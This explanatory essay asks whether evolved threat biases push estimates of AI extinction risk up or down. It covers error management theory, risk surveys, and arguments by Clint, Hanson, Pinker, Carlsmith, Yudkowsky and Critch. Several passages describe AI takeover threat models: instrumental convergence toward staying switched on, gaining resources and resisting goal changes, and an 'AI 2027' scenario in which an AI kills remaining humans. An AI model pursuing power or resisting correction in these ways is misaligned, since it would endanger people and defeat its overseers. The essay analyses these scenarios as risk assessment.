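# Which way evolved threat biases should push our estimates of AI risk

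## Two kinds of error, and why evolution may prefer one

In debates about whether artificial intelligence (AI) could cause human extinction or a catastrophe on a similar scale, some people regularly argue that fear of AI is suspect because humans evolved to over-detect threats. They reason that ancestors who ran from imaginary dangers left more descendants than ancestors who overlooked real ones, so people's estimates of the risk are probably too high. A psychologist made this argument in Quillette's *Irrational AI-nxiety* (2017), in reply to warnings about AI from the physicist Stephen Hawking and the entrepreneur Elon Musk. The psychologist wrote that very smart people can be very wrong, and that "their paranoia is a form of cognitive bias owed to our evolved psychology".

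Other writers agree that the human mind evolved for a different world but draw the opposite lesson. The column *Our Evolutionary Blindness to the AI Revolution* (2026) argues that people cannot grasp how fast AI is moving because they did not evolve to see it. It addresses the speed of progress, not the odds of catastrophe, but the same reasoning applied to risk would raise estimates.

Each argument uses a claim about ancestral minds to correct a present-day estimate. Whether that step works depends on the underlying theory, which is much narrower than "people are fearful".

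### A stick, a snake and a threshold

A walker in poor light sees something thin and curved beside the path that could be a snake or a stick. Jumping back from a stick is a false positive, or false alarm, which means treating a threat as real when it is not. Walking past a snake is a false negative, or miss, which means treating a real threat as absent. Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues observe in *The evolution of error* (2013) that people sometimes mistake sticks for snakes, which is harmless, but rarely mistake snakes for sticks, which can kill them.

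With the same eyes and the same light, the walker can only choose how much evidence to require before jumping. This amount is the detection threshold. Lowering it means missing fewer snakes but jumping at more sticks. Better light would reduce both errors, but it isn't always available.

Error management theory is a claim about where natural selection has set such thresholds. Haselton and Buss (2000), in *Error Management Theory*, started with devices like fire alarms. A missed fire does far more harm than a needless evacuation, so engineers build alarms that go off too easily. Such an alarm may make more mistakes in total than an unbiased one, but its mistakes are less harmful. Haselton and Buss argued that selection shaped minds the same way. Where one kind of mistake repeatedly did more harm to our ancestors' survival or reproduction than the other, people today should lean toward the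 less harmful one.

Their own tests were about courtship, not predators. They reasoned that an ancestral woman lost more by believing a man's false promise of commitment than by doubting a sincere one, and so predicted that women would underrate men's commitment. Among 217 undergraduates, women rated men's avoidance of commitment at 4.52 on a seven-point scale, while men rated it at 3.96. The evidence is weaker than the decimals suggest, since nobody could check either rating against what men actually intended. Still, the example shows that the theory doesn't always predict fear. It predicts a bias toward whichever error did less harm, which in some situations means optimism.

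### When a false alarm is worth its cost

In *The Paranoid Optimist* (2006), Haselton and Nettle expressed the idea with a formula from signal detection theory, the mathematics of distinguishing signals from noise. The formula can be derived in two steps.

Call the probability of a snake p, the cost of a false alarm F and the cost of a miss M, measuring both costs against what the right response would have cost. Ignoring the object costs p × M on average. Jumping back costs (1 − p) × F. Jumping is the better policy when

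p × M > (1 − p) × F, or equivalently p / (1 − p) > F / M.

So the odds of a snake must exceed the ratio of the two costs. Those odds depend on how common snakes are and on what the walker sees. The likelihood ratio measures the second of these: it is how many times more probable the evidence is if the object is a snake than if it is a stick. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, multiplies the starting odds by the likelihood ratio. Putting the two steps together gives the threshold:

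required likelihood ratio = [P(stick) / P(snake)] × [F / M].

To justify reacting, the evidence must favour a snake by a factor of at least the prior odds against one, multiplied by the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss.

Haselton and Nettle suppose nine sticks for every snake, a loss of 1 for a wasted jump and, at the top of their range, a loss of 50 for a miss. The required ratio is then 9 × 1/50, or 0.18. A ratio below 1 means the evidence favors a stick, so the walker should jump even at something that looks rather more like a stick than a snake. The walker should jump once the chance of a snake passes 1 in 51, about 2%. Of 1,000 objects that each have a 2% chance of being a snake, on average 20 are snakes and 980 are sticks. Jumping every time loses 980 units, compared with 20 × 50, or 1,000, for never jumping.

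Haselton and Nettle describe this result as jumping even though a stick is over five times more likely than a snake, which understates the odds. The evidence alone favours a stick by five and a half to one, and once we account for sticks being more common than snakes, the odds against a snake are about 50 to 1.

The next table shows that the harm from a miss matters a great deal. It uses the same nine-to-one mix and again sets the harm from a false alarm at 1.

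| Cost of a miss | Likelihood ratio required | Probability of a snake at which jumping pays |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 50% |
| 9 | 1 | 10% |
| 50 | 0.18 | 2% |
| 1,000 | 0.009 | 0.1% |

Haselton and Nettle treat a required ratio of 1 as neutral. By that standard, the best policy in the top row is biased against seeing snakes, because snakes are rare and the ones in this case are not very dangerous. The best policy favors alarm only when a miss is harmful enough to make up for the rarity of the threat.

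The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse had reached much the same result from medicine. Bodies cough, vomit and panic far more often than they need to, and he wanted to know why selection had not fixed this. His answer is the smoke detector principle. Where a defence is cheap, going without it is disastrous and the danger is uncertain, a well-designed defence will give many false alarms. Nesse (2018), in *The smoke detector principle*, uses a noise that might be a lion. If fleeing costs 100 calories and an attack costs 10,000, fleeing pays whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. (He charges for the flight whether or not the lion is there, which is why his rule is simply the cost of the response over the cost of the harm.)

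Nesse adds that 99% of such responses will be false alarms. That figure holds only for noises right at the threshold, and louder ones will more often be lions. His earlier paper, *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), is more careful to specify this. It compares a panic that uses 300 kilocalories with an attack that does harm equivalent to 300,000, and finds that at the threshold 999 in 1,000 flights are false alarms. In *New Book on Evolutionary Psychiatry*, Nesse recalls that he could not at first believe his own calculations.

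A long run of false alarms therefore does not mean that a detector needs adjusting. Nesse, writing partly for doctors, advised that drugs blocking coughing or anxiety are often safe, because most of those episodes are unnecessary. But he warned that suppressing a patient's cough too much after surgery may lead to pneumonia.

The 2% in the snake example is an action threshold, the probability above which a precaution is worth taking. A walker who jumps at 2% may know that the thing is almost certainly a stick. Haselton and Nettle blur the distinction between believing something and acting on it, because they use "adopting a belief" to mean behaving or reasoning as if it were true. Researchers dispute whether selection distorts beliefs or only the readiness to act on them, which matters here because an estimate of AI risk is a statement of belief.

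### What the theory needs before it applies

Error management theory has three preconditions. The first is uncertainty. If a cue always revealed whether a threat was present, there would be no errors to manage. As cues improve, a detector can give fewer false alarms without missing more threats.

The second is that the problem recurs. Selection works over many generations, so the same sort of decision has to come up repeatedly, and the same error has to be the more harmful one each time. Haselton and Nettle note that people learn to fear snakes and spiders on less evidence than they need to fear electrical outlets, guns or cars, though these are now much more dangerous. Selection has not had time to shape our response to these newer threats as it did with snakes and spiders.

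The third precondition is that the two errors do unequal harm. Almost any pair of errors meets it, since Johnson and colleagues put the odds that two errors did exactly equal harm over evolutionary time at essentially zero. The theory therefore applies widely, but it also makes it easy to predict that some bias exists. Predicting the bias's direction and size is harder, because a researcher needs to know how much harm each error did to people who lived tens of thousands of years ago. Researchers mostly estimate that harm by reasoning. Of the seventeen studies that Johnson and colleagues list as using error management logic, seven rest on what they call "narrative logic", one of these with experiments added, and nearly all the others rest on mathematical models.

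A bias in hearing easily meets the three conditions. A sound that grows louder usually comes from something approaching. Haselton and Nettle describe experiments in which the psychologist John Neuhoff and his colleagues moved loudspeakers on cables. Listeners heard sounds of rising intensity as approaching faster than matched sounds of falling intensity were receding, and they judged the rising sounds to be closer than falling ones at the same distance. Researchers call this effect auditory looming. Neuhoff's explanation is that bracing too early for a thrown rock or a predator does little harm, while bracing too late can be fatal.

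It is a good example partly because the bias affects what listeners report hearing, not just how quickly they duck. It is also about as favourable a case for the theory as there could be, because the problem is ancient, comes up constantly, and has a physical cue that hearing evolved to use.

Error management fits advanced AI less well. Nobody doubts the uncertainty, and one error is plainly worse than the other, but no ancestor ever met an artificial mind, so selection cannot have set a threshold for one. Anyone who argues from error management to AI has to name an older problem and show that people's minds handle AI as an instance of it. The psychologist in Quillette names the stranger from outside the group, whose tracks or abandoned campsite could mean an attack was coming. We can't use the formula to tell whether people who put numbers on AI risk are reacting to it as they would to a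 stranger's campsite, because that is a factual question.

### Four biases that pull on estimates

The debate also draws on four biases whose existence does not depend on any particular story about their origins.

Negativity bias is the tendency to give bad events and bad news more attention and weight than equally strong good ones. In one experiment that Haselton and Nettle cite, words for undesirable traits held people's attention longer than neutral or positive words. *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, attributes part of the alarm over AI to scary stories drawing bigger audiences than happy ones.

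Optimism bias, by contrast, is the tendency to expect fewer bad events and more good ones than the evidence supports, mainly for oneself. For example, people underestimate their own chances of falling ill.

Normalcy bias is the tendency to assume that things will go on as usual, even after warnings. It can lead a family to stay home after an evacuation order, even if they have lived through floods before. The neglect of unprecedented risks, by contrast, means giving too little weight to disasters that no one has experienced, as when people in a town whose river has never flooded see no reason to build a levee. Human extinction is the extreme case, since nobody can have lived through it.

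If these biases affect our estimates of AI risk at all, the first should raise them and the other three should lower them. Whether the net effect is to raise or lower them depends on how large each bias is, not on how many push each way.

### How far apart the estimates are

An AI risk estimate is the probability someone gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, sometimes by a stated date. People in the field often call it p(doom), but they don't all mean the same thing by doom. Some mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

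The best-known figures come from an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences or in leading journals, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025). For one question, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species, with no deadline specified. The median answer was 5%, but a minority gave very high numbers, which raised the mean to 16.2%. Kauk (2026) reanalysed those answers in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* and found that the middle 90% ranged from 0% to 70%.

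Odd wording does not seem to explain the median. The survey used four versions of the question. Three produced a median of 5% and the other 10%, according to the *FAQ* (2025) by AI Impacts, the research group that ran the survey. But the answers are three years old, and AI has changed a great deal since.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports newer forecasts from a panel of AI experts, surveyed between 19 May and 10 June 2026. The experts estimated the probability of a catastrophe, caused by AI, in which more than a tenth of the people alive die within five years. They did so under two assumptions about progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers; in the rapid case, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks. The median probability of such a catastrophe by 2100 was 2%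 in the slow case and 10% in the rapid one. Changing this one assumption therefore raises the median estimate fivefold, apart from any disagreement between experts.

The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster (someone with an outstanding record in forecasting contests) said 70%, and members of the general public said 35%. If evolved alarm were the main cause of these answers, we wouldn't expect the public to give the lowest estimate. But the experts' estimate may be higher simply because they know more about what AI can do.

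Survey answers depend at least as much on who is asked as on how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey of an audience at Harvard University, with a question adapted from the one the AI researchers had answered. Before the event, the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% band, around ten times the researchers' median. The audience had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and the question was worded slightly differently, so the gap is weak evidence about which group is closer to the truth.

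A forecaster with no evolutionary past would be a useful comparison, but language models may have absorbed human biases from the writing they learned from. Kauk put the researchers' question to 241 language models in November 2026 and got a median of 10%, with the middle 90% of the models between 3.5% and 15.8%. This is far narrower than the human spread, but the models' training text included published surveys of experts, and Kauk doubts that their answers are independent judgments.

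A bias that all humans inherit cannot on its own explain why one AI researcher answers 0% and another 70%. It could shift everyone's answer in the same direction, or affect some people more than others. If it shifts everyone's answer, the correction might be small compared with the disagreement. Halving the median researcher's 5% gives 2.5%, which is about as far from 70% as before. If it affects some people more, someone would have to work out which of the two researchers it affects more, and they could not do that from the evolutionary history both researchers share.

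## The case that evolved fear inflates estimates of AI risk

Writers who want estimates of AI risk to come down do not usually try to work out which researcher is the more biased. They hold that most people who take the danger seriously are reacting partly to something much older than AI. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. Natural selection made people over-detect certain threats, because missing a real one did so much harm.
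2. Advanced AI resembles one of those threats.
3. Some of the fear people feel about AI therefore comes from the detector, and they would feel it even if AI were safe.
4. Estimates that draw on this fear are too high, so people should lower them.

The writers disagree mostly about the second step. Some compare AI to a stranger and some to a rival group, while others think any bad news is enough to trigger evolved fear.

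### Strangers, ghosts and aliens

The psychologist Edward Clint made this argument in Quillette in 2017. He starts from the violence of life before courts and police, when outsiders were always a potential danger. Selection would have favoured people who grew wary at small signs of unfamiliar minds. Clint adds that this wariness should grow with the strangers' apparent strength, so the tracks of twenty people are scarier than the tracks of one, and a sophisticated weapon is scarier than a fishing pole. He suggests this may be why "strong" AI worries people most.

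Clint argues that this wariness extends beyond humans to aliens and ghosts. People imagine that aliens would cross interstellar space to conquer and plunder, which are human obsessions. In ghost stories, an ordinary person who dies becomes a remorseless psychopath but can still remember and speak, and believers never ask why. Clint thinks only an inborn distrust of outsiders explains these assumptions. He compares them to the sweaty palms people get on the glass walkway over the Grand Canyon, even though they are safe there.

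Ghost stories are weaker evidence of this bias than they seem. Storytellers choose frightening ghosts to entertain audiences, so the stories are a poor sample of what people believe about unseen minds. People have also believed in many protective unseen minds, such as guardian angels. Comparing fear of AI to fear on a walkway we know is safe assumes that AI is safe too, which is still in dispute.

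Clint's claim about strength doesn't help us tell bias from good judgement either. The experts in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey thought catastrophe more likely if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow. An evolved fear would produce that pattern, but so would a sober view that more capable machines can do more damage.

Clint also argues that the danger itself is doubtful. Pandas, sloths and baleen whales are far smarter than wasps, but nobody thinks of them as conquerors. Complex adaptations such as aggression "do not come free with human-like intelligence". Selection builds them over thousands or millions of years, and they last only where they stay useful. Clint expects humans to shape AI to serve them, as they did with dogs.

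The main arguments for AI risk, however, rest on instrumental goals rather than aggression. Instrumental goals are things worth having as a means to almost any end. A system pursuing a large, open-ended goal will usually get further if it stays switched on, controls more computers and energy, and stops people from changing its goal. It therefore has a reason to seek these things whatever its goal is, a claim known as instrumental convergence. Humans would then suffer without the system being hostile to them, much as birds do when a company clears a forest for a mine.

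In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker (2026) quotes from "AI 2027", the AI Futures Project's April 2025 forecast. In one ending, an AI covers the prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels, finds the remaining humans "too much of an impediment", and kills them with biological weapons. Pinker finds this far-fetched, and he may be right, but the AI in the story shows no lust for conquest.

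Clint's account of aggression allows for dangerous AI. He says a trait persists where conditions keep it useful. Control over resources is useful for nearly any large goal. To rule the danger out, he would have to show that AI systems won't pursue open-ended goals, or that their makers can reliably give them the goals they intend. His comparison with dogs assumes the makers have this control, but whether they do depends on how AI training works, not on how our ancestors reacted to campsites.

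His reassurance also relied on AI being weak at the time. He described one kind of AI that resembles parts of the human nervous system and "can do almost nothing", and another that is nothing like a brain but can play chess or diagnose illness. He thought human-like AI was unlikely within a few decades. This part of the essay is out of date. Today's language models are neural networks, the kind he dismissed, and Scott Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026) points out that an internal OpenAI model recently solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. Clint's story about strangers could still be true, but his claim that there is "little cause for alarm" now needs other support.

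Another psychologist, Iris Berent, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in *The real reason we're afraid of robots* (Los Angeles Times, 2020). She notes that stories of man-made creatures that rebel, such as the golem and Frankenstein's monster, are much older than computers. In her account, people instinctively divide the world into objects, which move only when something pushes them, and agents, which have minds and move themselves. A thinking machine fits neither category, which makes people uncomfortable, so they credit it with an immaterial mind and a will of its own. It then seems likely to rebel.

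Berent's argument doesn't depend on misses having done more harm than false alarms, so error management theory doesn't support it. She also relied on the AI of her time, citing Siri, which listed McDonald's restaurants when users asked for anything but McDonald's. But her conclusion was more careful than Clint's, as she conceded that none of this proves a robot rebellion impossible.

### Hanson's charge of "othering"

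The economist Robin Hanson thinks the bias comes from conflict between groups. In *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?* (Quillette, April 2023), he argues that frightened people coordinate against the source of their fear by "othering" it, or marking it out as dangerously different. He attributes the othering of AIs partly to prejudice against metal minds and partly to a fear of change, which fills the gaps in people's knowledge. In a passage quoted in the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?* (2024), Hanson says that talk of AIs becoming very different and very capable, possibly fast, triggers a general "fear-of-difference heuristic".

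Hanson also says his best single-factor explanation of why people disagree about AI risk is that some "other" the AIs more. This could explain the very wide spread in estimates, but it is circular unless someone measures othering separately from worry about AI.

Hanson backs the charge with an economic forecast. He expects many organisations to supply many competing AIs and to test them closely, because these organisations and their customers will bear most of the harm from mistakes. He accepts that a coalition of AIs could in principle seize everyone's property, but argues that today's working adults could also kill all the retirees and take their savings. He credits their restraint mainly to legal punishment, social disapproval and the fear of becoming the next target, rather than to kindness, and he expects similar pressures to restrain AIs.

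Hanson (2023) also argues, in *AI fear is mostly fear of future*, that future humans, like AI, will be strange to us. He expects the pace of technological and economic change to rise more than fiftyfold in the next century or so, and culture to change with it. Our descendants would then be more powerful than we are and hold values we might hate. Anyone who fears AI much more than they fear these descendants must think that humans are far less likely than AI to kill their elders, and Hanson asks how sure they are of that.

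In Carlsmith's account of the argument, people fear AIs more than future humans because they think AIs are more likely to kill people, overthrow governments and leave a worthless future. Hanson says these beliefs are false and concludes that the extra fear is only partiality towards one's own group. The argument's weak point is its reliance on those beliefs being false. Carlsmith points out that some differences do justify fear. If Bob, unlike you, has no objection to murder, it is reasonable to be wary of him, especially once he has power. Carlsmith adds that the people most worried about AI are generally happy to care about an AI's welfare if it can feel, and don't mind that it is made of silicon, which is hard to reconcile with a prejudice against metal minds.

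Carlsmith thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs that fit into human jobs will have human-like values. He also doubts that laws would keep protecting humans if AIs held most of the hard power. In the example of the retirees, workers expect to be old one day, so they have a personal reason not to make killing the old acceptable. An AI will never become human, though it might worry about what newer AIs would do to it.

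Carlsmith's argument is stronger than Hanson's. Carlsmith admits that he is somewhat uncomfortable with controlling the values of future minds, and he thinks Hanson is right to raise the issue. But the charge of othering establishes bias only if AIs will in fact behave tolerably well, and anyone who could show that would have little need for an argument about human psychology.

A reader who replied to Hanson's post objected that they and many of their friends welcome new technology but make an exception for superhuman AI. A general fear of change does not explain that exception. Hanson himself says most people dismiss detailed visions of the future as science fiction that "can't really happen" until something like ChatGPT makes the vision hard to ignore. That habit would lower estimates of AI risk. If he is right, fear of change raises estimates only among people who have stopped dismissing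 the idea.

### Bad news and the market for gravity

The loosest version of the argument relies on a general negativity bias rather than a fear of strangers or rival groups. *How ‘Negativity Bias’ Skews the Conversation About Artificial Intelligence* (2023), a post from the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, traces "AI doomism" to this bias, an old survival instinct that may be less helpful now that life is safer. But the post deals mainly with jobs, and it ends by accepting that many people will probably face serious disruption from AI. It doesn't address the probability of extinction, so it is little help in correcting estimates of that risk.

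In an essay adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, Pinker observes that nobody can replay history thousands of times and count the disasters, so a stated probability of 0.01 or 0.0001 is "essentially a readout of the assessor's subjective confidence". He thinks these estimates tend to be too high, partly because of negativity bias and partly because of availability bias, the habit of judging how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind. People who can picture more ways for things to go wrong therefore give higher estimates. He also blames social pressure, because people who warn of doom seem responsible and people who stay measured seem naive. This pressure would exist even if evolution had left us with no bias.

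If such probabilities only reflect people's confidence, however, Pinker's objection applies to his own view that the danger is slight as well as to an estimate of 20%. To show that estimates are inflated, he would also need to show that the upward pressures on them outweigh the downward ones, and the essay measures neither.

Pinker also argues directly against two scenarios, one in which an AI seeks power and one in which it destroys us as a side effect of pursuing some other goal. He says the first confuses intelligence with dominance, which go together in humans because of how humans evolved. The second, he says, requires engineers who are brilliant enough to build an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control without testing it, and an AI that is a genius but makes elementary errors of understanding.

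Commenters on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling*, a forum post about a 2022 exchange, complain that Pinker does not seem to know about instrumental convergence. This is a fair objection to his argument about dominance, since an AI could seek power merely as a means to another goal. His point about testing is stronger, because he asks why an AI's makers would not notice the problem when they tested it. But an AI could be dangerous without misunderstanding its makers, since it could know exactly what they wanted and still pursue something else that its training had instilled.

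Much of Pinker's essay is about the harm false alarms do. He blames the nuclear arms race of the 1960s on a mythical "missile gap" with the Soviet Union, and notes that fear of an uncertain nuclear threat served to justify the 2003 invasion of Iraq. He also worries about fatalism. In a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries, most of those who expected our way of life to end within a century agreed that people have to focus on looking after themselves and those they love. According to notes by AI Impacts, Hanson worries that if people sound the alarm too early, the public will learn to treat it as scaremongering and ignore it when the problem becomes acute.

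*Enlightened concerns of tomorrow*, a reply to Pinker, objects that he offers no way to weigh these harms against a possible catastrophe and no threshold at which a threat would deserve concern. Also, if talk of doom does harm, that is a reason to demand more evidence before sounding the alarm or taking drastic precautions. It is not a reason to lower the risk estimate, because the harm does not make the threat any less likely to be real.

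In *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, Pinker (2026) stands by his claim that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous", though according to the subtitle the dangers of AI are real. He was still making the case in late November on a podcast that covers whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power (Shermer 2026, *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up*).

Alexander, a co-author of "AI 2027" who has put the chance of extinction between one in five and one in three, replied in October. He first takes up Pinker's argument about the nature of intelligence rather than the psychology of fear. Pinker holds that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answers by pointing to Pinker's record. In 2023, for example, Pinker noted that AI couldn't work out that someone alive in the morning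 and evening was also alive in the afternoon, and wrote "I doubt it will improve exponentially". Later models went far beyond such puzzles. Pinker therefore underrated AI's progress, which is a good reason to discount his sense of what AI can't do, but doesn't show that a very capable AI would turn on people.

A more sympathetic doubt comes from within the community that worries about AI. In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, Valentine (2025) relays a friend's comparison between talk about the threat and a Shepard tone, a looping sound that seems to rise forever. Valentine accepts that AI has advanced, but suggests that people reconsider their focus on doom if the situation in 2028 feels basically as it did in June 2025. Valentine admits that this wording is vague, though the proposal does set a date for checking.

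### Where a fear comes from and whether it is true

An evolutionary explanation of a fear does not by itself show that the fear is mistaken. Someone whose fear of snakes comes from natural selection may still be near a dangerous snake. A person can also accept the explanation without feeling any safer. In Quillette's *Rational AI-nxiety* (2017), a neurologist agreed with Clint that people have an evolved and unnecessary fear of AI, but argued that AI still endangers humanity by wearing away memory and concentration.

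The origin of a belief matters when nothing else supports it. Suppose someone puts the risk at 30% purely out of dread, and would feel the same dread about a harmless machine. They should replace that estimate with one based on the other evidence, which could support 1% or 40%. Someone who reached 30% by thinking about instrumental goals doesn't need to make this correction, unless dread made their reasoning seem better than it was.

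*Red teaming existential risk from AI* similarly suggests that worry about AI comes from a general foreboding about the future combined with motivated reasoning. This form of the argument is the hardest to dismiss, because it applies even to people who can give reasons for their estimates. Researchers could test it by checking whether people who feel less dread find the same arguments for AI risk less convincing, even when they know just as much about AI.

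Even a successful test would not show how far estimates should fall. Clint recommends being "cautiously optimistic", Hanson calls many of the fears "unfounded or overblown", and Pinker distrusts the numbers altogether, but none of them gives a figure for the correction. Cutting the median researcher's estimate from 5% to either 4% or one in a million would satisfy the fourth step of the argument.

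## The case that familiar biases make people underestimate AI risk

Writers who argue for higher estimates of AI risk start from our ancestral past, as Clint does, but they stress the dangers that evolved fears miss. Those fears respond to things people can see or hear, such as a snake on the path or a stranger near the camp. An AI catastrophe provides no such cue, because it lies in the future, nobody has lived through one, and the case for expecting it is abstract reasoning about how software might behave. On this view, people are slow to learn to fear AI, as they are with cars and electrical outlets.

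Feeling no fear of AI does not by itself lower a person's estimate of the risk, because someone who feels none can still study the arguments and put the risk at 30%. The case for underestimation works only if people treat their own calm as a sign of safety, or make some other error when they think about remote disasters. Its proponents therefore rely less on evolution than on errors that psychologists have found in experiments.

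### Yudkowsky's chapter on global risks

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about AI for decades, collected many of these errors in a 2008 book chapter, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*. The chapter covers disasters ranging from asteroids to engineered viruses. Several of the biases it describes would lower estimates of risk.

One such bias is availability, which Pinker blames for estimates that are too high. Yudkowsky argues that it makes estimates too low, because nobody can recall a human extinction. He compares people to residents of flood plains who treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen.

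People also tend to underestimate the chance that at least one of several unlikely events will happen. If humanity faces seven independent dangers, each with a 10% chance of happening, the chance of escaping all seven is 0.9⁷, or 48%, so the chance that at least one happens is 52%. *Human biases and remedies in AI safety and alignment contexts* (Roy-Stang and Davies, 2025) describes an experiment with the same odds. Participants could bet on drawing at least one red marble in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, or on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red. They consistently chose the second bet, which wins only 48% of the time. Roy-Stang and Davies argue that people will make the same mistake about AI if there are many unlikely-looking ways for humans to lose control of it.

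But people in the marble experiment also overestimated the chance that every event in a chain would happen, and catastrophe can look like such a chain. Someone has to build a very capable AI, the AI has to pursue harmful goals, its makers have to miss this, and it has to overpower everyone who resists. A sceptic can say that worried people overestimate the chance of all this happening, but a worried person can answer that safety is what depends on a chain, because every developer has to get every powerful system right. The experiment doesn't show which description fits.

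Detail distorts estimates further. Yudkowsky cites a study in which one group of professional forecasters estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that it and the United States would then suspend relations. The second group gave higher probabilities, though adding a condition cannot make an outcome more likely. A vivid scenario such as "AI 2027" could raise estimates of AI risk in the same way. Yudkowsky points out that a detailed story about why everything will be fine could lower them.

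Of the familiar biases, the affect heuristic comes closest to explaining why people would underestimate AI risk. People often judge both risks and benefits from one overall good or bad feeling. When researchers gave people information that made a technology such as nuclear power seem more beneficial, they also thought it less risky, although they had learned nothing about its risks. Yudkowsky offers himself as an example. He once expected greater benefits from AI than from any other technology, and it gave him "not the least anxiety". After years of closer study, he still expected those benefits, but AI worried him more than the other technologies did.

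This bias lowers risk estimates only among people who like AI. That probably includes most of the people who build it, but public attitudes have become less favorable. Dahlgren's *Is AI safety the new climate change?* reports that 50% of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life in September 2025, up from 37% in 2021. The same bias should raise risk estimates among the concerned half.

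People who hold this view could make a stronger argument from Yudkowsky's evidence on overconfidence than they usually do. Psychologists asked people which of two causes of death was more common, and what odds they would give that their answer was right. Answers given at 100 to 1 were right 73% of the time, and answers given at a million to one were right 90% of the time. Yudkowsky concludes that when an expert calls something a million-to-one chance without good data or a well-tested model, the true odds are probably nearer 20 to 1.

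Overconfidence affects people who are sure of doom as well as those who are sure of safety. But in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, low answers were far more common than very high ones, so if extreme answers are too extreme, correcting them would raise more estimates than it lowered. This argument is loose, because a question about one particular catastrophe is unlike a question with two plausible answers, and most imaginable catastrophes never happen. It is still relevant to estimates as low as one in a million.

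Yudkowsky includes evidence that points the other way. In the studies he cites, people greatly overestimated rare causes of death, and their errors closely followed newspaper coverage. He also complains that journalists treat the *Terminator* films as a historical precedent for dangerous AI. Yet at the end of the chapter, he lists films among the reasons for complacency because they show the world being saved.

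### How developers could misjudge their own systems

The researcher Andrew Critch considered the narrower question of what might mislead a team about the AI it has just built. He drafted his answer in 2018 for the report that became Critch and Krueger's *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020). A prospective co-author asked him to remove it, fearing that AI academics would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science. Critch later published the passage separately and said he still believed it.

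Critch is concerned with "prepotent" AI, meaning AI that humanity could not stop from transforming the world once someone deployed it. A team might not notice that its system is prepotent, or might notice but wrongly believe that the system is aligned, meaning here that its behaviour is compatible with human survival. Psychology was then in a crisis over experiments that other researchers could not reproduce, so Critch chose biases that had replicated well.

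The illusion of control is the tendency to overrate one's influence over an outcome. Critch thinks it is especially relevant because people cannot, by definition, control a prepotent system. A team that had always been able to correct its earlier models might assume that it could correct a prepotent one too. Roy-Stang and Davies add that the illusion seems to get worse under stress and competition, which would make it worst in a race between companies.

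Scope insensitivity is the failure of intuitive judgements to keep up with large differences in size. A team might give a system that could affect billions of people barely more scrutiny than one that could affect thousands. Later, a team that has spent years on a powerful design that is hard to align might keep going instead of switching to a safer one. This is escalation of commitment, or the sunk cost fallacy, and Critch cites evidence that software teams are particularly prone to it.

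The mere-exposure effect is the tendency to like things more as they become familiar. Critch cites a review of 208 experiments that found it robust. Engineers who work with a system every day could come to feel it is safe because they are used to it. Optimism bias could lead them to think their system is safer than their rivals', much as people think they are less likely than their peers to get divorced. It could also lead them to doubt that the system could kill them, even if they accept that it could hurt somebody.

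None of this shows that the researchers' median of 5% is too low. Most survey respondents are not judging a system they built, and escalation of commitment could lead a team to continue even if it estimated the danger correctly.

The list is a stronger objection to another argument, used by both Pinker and Hanson, that developers will test their AIs. Critch gives reasons why a team might test its system and still misread the results. If he is right, developers' biases make an accident more likely, and even an unbiased outsider should take them into account. Forecasters who had assumed that developers would judge their own systems well should then raise their estimates of the risk, but those who already expect developers to be careless don't need to.

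### Disasters that come without practice

Engineers usually learn to judge danger from smaller failures. The law professor Jonathan Wiener calls the problem of disasters that give no such chance "the tragedy of the uncommons" (Wiener 2016, *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*). In the tragedy of the commons, people ruin a shared resource, such as a fishery, because each gains by taking more. Societies often solve that problem because they can see the fish running out and learn to cooperate. A rare global catastrophe may arrive without any earlier losses to learn from.

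According to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk's summary of the lecture, Wiener named three main causes of neglect: the "unavailability heuristic", by which people overlook what they cannot recall; mass numbing, by which huge numbers of victims leave people unmoved; and underdeterrence, or too little pressure on people not to create the risk. Only the first is clearly about misjudging probability. People who are numb to a billion deaths, for example, may still know how likely those deaths are.

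Wiener also predicts that experts will worry more than the public about rare catastrophes, although the public usually worries more about risks it has experienced. The Forecasting Research Institute's results fit this prediction, since its experts thought a deadly or very costly AI disaster was much more likely than the public did. But that disaster is far smaller than the ones Wiener has in mind, and we can't tell from the gap alone which group is wrong.

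Wiener himself had already noted a difficulty. In a 2005 book review, he discussed the judge Richard Posner's claim that people pay too little attention to unlikely catastrophes. He pointed out that research by Paul Slovic, Elke Weber and others complicates this claim, because people sometimes neglect routine risks and exaggerate rare ones that they dread. Neither the review nor the lecture summary establishes whether people treat AI catastrophe as a risk to dread or one to ignore.

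### Caring too little and believing too little

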